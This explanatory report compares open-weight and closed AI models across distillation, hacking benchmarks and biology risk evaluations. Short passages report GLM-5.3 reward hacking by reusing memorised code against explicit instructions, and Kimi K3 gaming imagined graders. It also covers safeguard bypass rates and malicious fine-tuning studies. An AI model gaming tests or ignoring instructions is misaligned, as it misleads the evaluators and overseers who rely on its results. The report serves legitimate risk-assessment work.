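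Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The May 2025 version of R1 slightly outscored xAI's Grok 3, which was three months older and used almost 90 times as much training compute. This is an extreme case, because Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 was inefficient for its size. Epoch's rough guess is that o1 used ten times as much compute as R1.

### How distillation works

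Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original version, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. If a teacher continues "The forecast is for" with "rain" 60% of the time, "snow" 30% and "sun" 10%, the student learns more from those three numbers than it would from the word "rain" alone.

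A closed model's customers mostly see only the text, but that is enough for the version that Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes as the usual one today:

1. Write a large number of prompts that call for the skill the student needs.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, including its reasoning if it shows any.
3. Throw out the answers that are wrong or badly written.
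4. Train the student to predict the remaining answers, word by word.

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that DeepSeek used this method on its own model, R1, by training small Qwen and Llama models on text that R1 had written. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 94% of the problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97% for R1, and answered 62% of GPQA Diamond's science questions, compared with 72% for R1. The smallest model trained this way, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science.

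A stronger model can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. The stronger model can write the tasks or score the attempts. But the model being trained still has to make the attempts and learn from them, and its developer needs the computing power for that.

### How much of the catching up is distillation?

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of broad ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. That would offset a good part of the disadvantage in computing power, but not all of it. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of that project, so it can explain at most a sixfold saving.

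Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks the effect of distillation is oversold. A stronger model's answers give a student model a very good start in reasoning, Beren writes, but they are far from the main reason for Chinese progress, and losing access to them wouldn't hold Chinese laboratories back much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts only a temporary setback, which would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies, since those companies have plenty of their own data.

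US developers describe much greater dependence. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and said the three had gone through resellers that run large networks of accounts. The prompts focused on coding, reasoning and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

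Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment methods and other records. This is detailed evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers, but it doesn't measure how much their models improved as a result. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to improvement, since MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of them and DeepSeek for only 1%, yet two months later DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated. Anthropic also has a stake in how much distillation matters, because it supports export controls and argues that people who see Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed are overlooking distillation.

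In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In July, the US government accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, and China replied that its AI industry had advanced independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers outside the dispute said evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

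China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, but complains that the companies broke its terms of service and its ban on access from China. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, explained the complaint differently in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), from the same newspaper. He said Anthropic was trying to stop others from advancing the way it had.

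Some distillation now goes from Chinese models to US ones. The US company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its model Inkling, according to *America’s Open-Model Paradox* by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia notes that this was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of their models. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert expects more developers to choose open-weight teachers, which would weaken the claim that open models depend on copying Claude or GPT. But an open-weight teacher is itself behind the frontier, so it is probably less useful to a laboratory trying to reach it.

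### Somebody has to publish

A company can catch up with the frontier and keep its weights private. In March 2026, the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena was ByteDance's closed Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, with 1,464 points, while the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5, had 1,454. The open-weight lag therefore depends on which companies release their weights as well as on how good their models are.

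Meta's decisions show how much one company can affect the gap. Until July 2024, US and European open-weight models such as Meta's Llama kept the gap smaller. When the WeirdML team repeated its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, the gap before that date was notably larger, but the later results hardly changed. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open release in an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". In April 2026, Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private, although it reportedly planned to publish versions of its new models eventually.

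Alibaba has likewise kept Qwen3-Max closed. But Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in 2025 and gave DeepSeek's success as a reason. The strongest new open-weight models of 2026 came from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and Amazon joined them in December with Ergo. If the Chinese companies had kept their weights private, the lag in December would have been about twice as long.

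Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish their models. Most office work doesn't need the best model available, as Axios notes, so a slightly weaker one can win customers if it is cheap and they can adapt it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use helps developers improve their models, which attracts more users. By March 2026, people had made over 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Luong argues that this shared work helps Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier despite their shortage of chips. Luong also argues that publishing models strengthens China's industrial position, which gives the state an interest in it too.

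Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that people will use it. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same point. When an open-weight model does become popular, other companies can earn much of the money from it. Fireworks, a US company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day by August 2026, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. A developer that needs income to train its next model therefore has a reason to keep its best one closed.

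## How far behind are they at hacking?

Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four to seven months in most hacking tests of 2026, a shorter lag than in 2025. The lag varies by skill. An attacker has to find a vulnerability, develop an exploit (a working way to abuse it) and often take many more steps to get through a network. By August 2026, the best open-weight model was nearly as good at developing exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. But it was well behind the newest closed models at attacks that require many steps.

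### Short tasks and a long attack

The UK institute AISI gave models 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. Someone with a technical background but little security experience can usually do 18 of them. Another 25 suit professionals with one to three years' experience, 19 suit those with three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

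GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months in this test, and AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better.

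The simulation probably shows a longer lag because its steps depend on one another. A model that lacks one skill fails only the short tasks that need it, but in the simulation it gets stuck and never reaches the later steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't keep following a long plan.

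Small differences in reliability also compound over a long attack. If a single failure ended the attack, a model that succeeded at each step 98% of the time would complete all 32 steps in 52% of attempts, while one that succeeded 95% of the time would do so in 19%. Real models can retry a step, so the effect is weaker in practice.

AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulations. They are also easier than a real attack on a well-defended company, since nobody is monitoring the network and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

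AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The evidence that the gap has narrowed since then comes from two models from 2026, so one unusually good release could account for much of the change. But AISI probably underestimates what open-weight models can do, because its researchers didn't tune the test setup to each one.

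The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models being compared always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. Someone could run the simulation 71 times with V4 Pro for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

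### Exploits for a browser

CAISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind. In its July assessment, the model's overall hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model is given a known flaw and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Each flaw has up to 16 achievements, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code, and the model's score is the share of all available achievements that it earns. CAISI's own test, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

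| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No result | About 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

These scores make GLM-5.2 look weaker than its early press did. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described it as rivalling Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in its abilities as an agent, at roughly half the cost. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as either model.

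The score gap was wide because closed models had just improved very quickly. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview appeared in April, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. AISI warned in July that its lag figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

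CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters for these tests, so the scores show what the models can do, but an ordinary customer would find some requests blocked. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse once when CAISI checked its safeguards on ten ExploitBench tasks. A weaker model that always complies can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses some requests.

The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot released its weights in late July. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than CAISI had found earlier that month, so differences of two or three points on this benchmark mean little.

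The gap is larger than the percentage shows, because Kimi K3 earned all its credit for partial achievements. The most serious outcome is an exploit that can run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 did not build one for any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so for 20 of them on average.

Kimi K3 did better in the simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, which shows it can take over a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone gives it initial access and tells it to attack. Four public closed models had already completed the simulation, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven runs out of ten.

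Neither institute sells AI or security products, so their results are more trustworthy than most in this field. CAISI does have a stake in the results, however, because it belongs to a government that regards Chinese AI as a rival. The UK institute's similar findings are some reassurance against bias.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai's own description, *GLM-5.3*, instead says that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training. All the improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, and the largest gains were in developing exploits.

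Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a large collection of known software flaws, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%. This is only weak evidence that the models are equally good at hacking, because Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that some of its tasks are faulty and the best models already score about as high as those faults allow.

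The other score was 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview in July. Z.ai had a commercial reason to report good results, and it may have run the test differently from CAISI. But Japan's AI Safety Institute later confirmed the size of the improvement, finding that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

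In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind leading US systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts (12%), while Mythos Preview produced 56 (14%).

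A difference of six exploits is too small to show which model is better. If both had the same true success rate and the attempts were independent, chance would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. The test is also too small to prove that they are equal, since Mythos Preview's true rate could be about six percentage points higher. Still, Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench in July, and a month later an open-weight model was producing them about as often as Mythos Preview. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that GLM-5.3 had also built working exploits for the Firefox browser in a controlled test (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

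Anthropic had something to gain from finding that GLM-5.3 was dangerous, because it competes with Z.ai and had justified withholding Mythos Preview by predicting that such abilities would spread. Anthropic's post also points out that Z.ai's safeguards are weak. In its tests, simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. But Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate how closely a cheaper rival matched its own model. CAISI's estimate also supports the result, because the leading US systems four months before GLM-5.3 came out were Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

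### Longer attacks and remembered code

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model had to choose its own route, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover when something failed. It refused none of the attacks and completed 3 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 out of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

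*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 is the right comparison, GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind on attacks of this kind, which fits AISI's finding that the lag is longer on long attacks. The comparison is rough because no one has published how many of the same 13 attacks GPT-5.2 completed.

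GLM-5.3's result also can't be compared directly with older scores from Irregular's test. Irregular counted an attack for GLM-5.3 if any run succeeded, which gives 3 out of 13, or 23%. The older scores, which Epoch AI lists as 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, are the share of all runs that succeeded. GLM-5.3's share of successful runs could be much lower than 23%, so it may not rank between those two models.

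In another part of the evaluation, Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Researchers reviewed the successful runs with the help of an AI agent and found that the model had drawn on remembered code in about 80% of them. This code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes confirmed a flaw it had already found.

This broke no rules in that test. In another test, Irregular explicitly told the model not to write out code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, which means getting a result that earns a good mark while ignoring the purpose of the task.

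Remembered code makes a model look better at finding flaws than it is. When a tester plants a flaw in a familiar program, a model that remembers the original can notice what has changed. A real, undiscovered flaw is usually in the original too, so remembering it would help much less. Irregular observed closed models using remembered code too, so both open and closed models' scores on such tests may be too high. The measured lag would be wrong only if some models benefited more than others. Irregular found this problem in separate tests, so it doesn't affect GLM-5.3's three completed attacks.

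Irregular's business is AI security, so it benefits when companies worry about what AI models can do. It also has ties to developers of closed models, several of which publish results from its test in their safety documents.

### Why the estimates for GLM-5.3 differ

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI is a version of its general index that combines hacking tests. In June 2026, it drew on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. They included AISI's short tasks and simulations, ExploitBench, CyberGym and Irregular's simulated attacks.

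In October, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on this index, the highest of any open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list it between GPT-5.4, released in March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, which scored 162. Mythos Preview scored 165. Barry concluded from this in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier.

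This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected defenders on 7 April, so an open-weight model exactly as good would still have been six and a half months behind when Mantell and Stewart wrote on 23 October. Closed models had improved in the meantime, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171.

Dates also explain most of the difference between Epoch's estimate and CAISI's four months. The earliest closed models on Mantell and Stewart's list to beat GLM-5.3's score were Mythos Preview, on 7 April, and GPT-5.5, on 23 April. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, when the lag on Epoch's index was between four and five months. Epoch's figure of six or more months counts up to late October, whereas AISI and CAISI counted only up to GLM-5.2's release when they tested that model. The higher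 figure therefore doesn't show that open-weight models had fallen further behind since those tests.

GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, while Anthropic found little difference between them. The results may differ because the evaluations covered different skills. Anthropic tested browser exploits, and Z.ai's training had improved exploit development most. The index also includes long attacks on networks, where Irregular found GLM-5.3 weaker. Chance may have contributed too, since Mantell and Stewart caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

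Epoch AI doesn't sell security products, although OpenAI has paid for one of its mathematics benchmarks. Its estimate predates two important releases, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed Claude Fable 5.2, so the lag in December could be shorter or longer.

### What the surrounding software adds

A model needs other software, called a harness, to attack or inspect anything. The harness gives the model tools, controls what it sees and may check its answers. Most tests are designed to compare models under similar conditions, but an attacker or defender can build a better harness. Some security researchers argue that, with a good enough harness, weaker open-weight models can find many of the same flaws as the best closed ones.

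In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared open-weight models with Anthropic's Claude Opus. The open-weight models did worse on harder software, but a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, matched Opus throughout. It had the same base model as GLM-5, and Iozzo concluded that post-training mattered more than architecture.

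AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, went further, claiming that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In June, it also claimed that its own system was already outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). AISLE profits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model.

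Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, give these claims some independent support. Its maintainers had reportedly searched the code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview scanned it. Mythos Preview then reported five problems, but four were false alarms and the other was a minor vulnerability. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the earlier tools had. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

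These results don't show that open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview. Iozzo's comparison was with Opus, a less capable line of models. Recognising a flaw that someone else has already found is also easier than finding it in a large program, where a model has to search mostly sound code without raising too many false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, which saves human experts a lot of time.

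A better harness can help closed models too, so if an open-weight model with a good harness matches Opus with an ordinary one, the gap may reopen once Opus gets the good harness. But that doesn't help an attacker who can't get a closed model to cooperate. An open-weight model with the best available harness is a better guide to the danger from such attackers than any test that gives every model the same basic tools. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that testing models in isolation seriously understates the risk, although the company sells cybersecurity services and would gain from greater alarm.

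The argument about harnesses is strongest for finding vulnerabilities. Many copies of a cheap model can search different parts of a program at once, and a harness can discard some of their mistakes. Nobody has a good measurement of the lag in this skill. When Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in June, it found no public benchmark for spotting flaws in source code that the best models hadn't saturated. Companies that used Mythos Preview reported many more vulnerabilities than before, but they had also received large amounts of free computing credit to look for them, so the increase doesn't show how much better the model was.

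The advance was clearer in exploit development. Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into full control of a program, which earlier models could rarely do. Kimi K3 failed to do this with any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, which suggests that open-weight models still lacked the skill in July 2026, even if they could already find many of the flaws. GLM-5.3 had the skill by the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders.

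## How far behind are they in biology?

Open-weight models seem to be about four or five months behind closed ones in biology, which is close to the general lag. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, puts the gap at around four months. In July 2026, the company LatchBio tested Kimi K3 on short tasks in drug development and the analysis of large biological datasets. Its report, *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, says the model performed much like Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about five months old. Kimi K3 also spent a lot of effort guessing what a grader would reward, even when there was no grader, so its scores may overstate its ability.

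The nonprofit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2 in August and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, The Next Web reported.

These estimates rest on much less public evidence than the ones for hacking. Many test questions are hazardous, so evaluators keep them private, and laboratory experiments take weeks. The estimates also depend on which test is used. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that the Virology Capabilities Test, written by SecureBio and others, is far more informative than two common alternatives, LAB-Bench and WMDP. The virology test's 322 questions cover practical problems such as working out why an experiment failed, while the other two draw more on published or textbook knowledge.

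Closed models passed human experts on that test long ago. SecureBio measured 52% for GPT-5.5 in April. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in November, compared with 21.6% for the experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). If open-weight models are four months behind, the best of them probably beat the experts too. A lag protects people only until open-weight models are capable enough to make an attack easier, and nobody knows what score corresponds to that.

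### Willingness and ability

GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that SaferAI set. In July, CAISI had found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. On SecureBio's BioTIER test, which checks whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones, the most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused less than half.

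A model can willingly give a long, detailed answer that is wrong, so willingness to answer does not show ability. CAISI's test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a test of proteins designed by language models, in which a model's refusals were a poor guide to how risky its designs were.

A model that refuses hazardous requests may still be very capable. GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in one of SecureBio's hazardous tests when its public safeguards were on. An early version with the same underlying model but with the external biology filters switched off refused only 2%.

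Refusals can therefore distort the measured lag. Counting them as wrong answers makes cautious closed models look weaker than they are, which makes the lag look shorter. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, but then models are scored on different questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of a test about dangerous pathogens and still outscored the much newer GPT-5.5, but the few questions it answered may have been easier.

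For the blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a molecular biologist asked several models a harmless question about a method for removing human cells from patient samples, and graded the answers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% at maximum effort, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question graded by one person isn't enough to rank the models, and the refusal doesn't show what Opus 5.5 knows.

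Refusal rates also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the share of harmless questions one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A determined attacker can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so the model's ability is a better guide than its refusal rate to what that attacker could do.

### Training a model towards misuse before release

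In August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone misused it. An attacker could retrain the model to do things it couldn't do when released, so OpenAI's researchers retrained it themselves, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning to make the model better at tasks related to creating biological threats, and gave it web access during training.

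OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* compared the retrained gpt-oss with closed and open-weight models. It did worse than o3, a closed model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. The retrained gpt-oss was perhaps slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but it didn't advance the frontier much. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

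On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Two other open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well.

Malicious fine-tuning gives a more realistic estimate of the danger than counting refusals. But it shows only the worst that one team can achieve with the methods available at the time, and attackers can keep working on the weights for years. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it wanted to release the model.

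Newer models have made both of the study's comparisons out of date. OpenAI had already begun treating its strongest systems as High in biology in July 2025, as a precaution, and it later did the same with GPT-5.2. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 in overall ability. If that also holds in biology, which CAISI didn't test separately, open-weight models have passed the level of ability at which gpt-oss seemed safe to publish.

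The other comparison was with open-weight models already available. That standard loosens with every release, so small additions to the risk can accumulate. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer could also try to make its model worse only at hazardous biology, by removing texts or biological data on dangerous subjects before training so that the model never learns them. If this worked, an open-weight model could be a few months behind closed models in general ability but years behind in the field where the danger is greatest.

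O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering pretraining data on language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering can lower performance in the chosen field and leave other abilities largely intact. Undoing filtering also often takes much more computing power than undoing refusals added after the main training, because the attacker has to teach the model something new. Some developers have cited filtering as a reason their weights are safe to publish.

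O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when they gave it a text containing the answer. People who know a subject are better at searching for information about it, so a filtered model might still be less useful than one that already has the knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that nobody has directly tested this in large models.

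Retraining is a more serious problem for specialised biology models, which learn from biological data such as protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained a series of protein models without viral proteins. This made the models worse at predictions about viruses but left them about as good at predictions about other proteins. The effect grew with model size, up to the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. But further training on the missing kinds of data restored the lost performance, and cost about $80 in computing time even for the largest model.

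That price doesn't apply to large language models, which are hundreds of times bigger and learn from text. It also leaves out the cost of finding suitable data and someone able to do the work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI coding assistants are lowering the skill required, and concludes that filtering slows attackers but doesn't stop them.

There is little sign so far that filtering has held back the leading open-weight language models. If it had, they should lag further behind in biology than they do in general, but the available estimates of the two lags are about the same.

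For specialised models there is often no lag, because their developers typically publish the weights, according to AISI. Some developers, however, withhold details of their tools, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether other people could recreate such tools with AI agents. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards achieved 78% to 107% of the published performance, depending on the task. If open-weight models acquire the same skill, withholding a tool's details will protect it for less time. But NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, expects companies' private datasets to widen the gap between open and closed biology models (*AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, 2026).

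### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Knowing the answer to a virology question doesn't mean someone can do the experiment. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest test of whether AI helps people do the lab work. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete practical tasks modelled on virus research. Some had AI models and the others had only the internet.

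The two groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore couldn't rule out a slight hindrance or a large benefit.

A lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from hands-on practice, may explain only some of the novices' failures. In one task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 succeeded. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, while others had used the wrong method. Only 29 had begun the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, compared with 21% among all 56.

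Much of the failure therefore came before the laboratory work, at a step where good advice should have helped. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, including several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The 41% may be too optimistic for the whole group, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. A new trial is needed to measure how much the improved advice helps.

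The result is most reassuring about models from mid-2025. The best open-weight models have since passed that level in general ability, so it is less reassuring about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. The trial also tested only novices. Trained biologists may get more out of the same model because they can ask better questions and notice errors.

Biologists disagree about how much a lack of laboratory experience protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that policymakers rely too heavily on this protection, because some forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. NTI's experts still see physical laboratory work as a significant constraint, and note that automated laboratories can't yet handle the range of tasks a human researcher does.

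### How long biological defences take

The fastest vaccine developed against a new disease took more than twice as long as a lag of four or five months. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. Moderna had given its vaccine to a first volunteer after 65 days. Most of the remaining time went on clinical trials and manufacturing, which better AI advice would shorten less than it would shorten design. Distribution took longer still, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

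Defenders would also have to know what to prepare for. They can use a model that is good at hacking to find the flaws that need patches, but they can't use one that is good at virology to find out which disease an attacker would choose. Researchers can develop vaccines for likely threats in advance, but they can't finish one for an unknown virus during the lag.

Disease surveillance can detect an outbreak whatever its cause, but it takes time to build. In September 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a national programme to test sewage for the Covid-19 virus. By February 2022, 17 months later, the programme had more than 400 testing sites. It was looking for a known virus, which is easier than detecting a new one.

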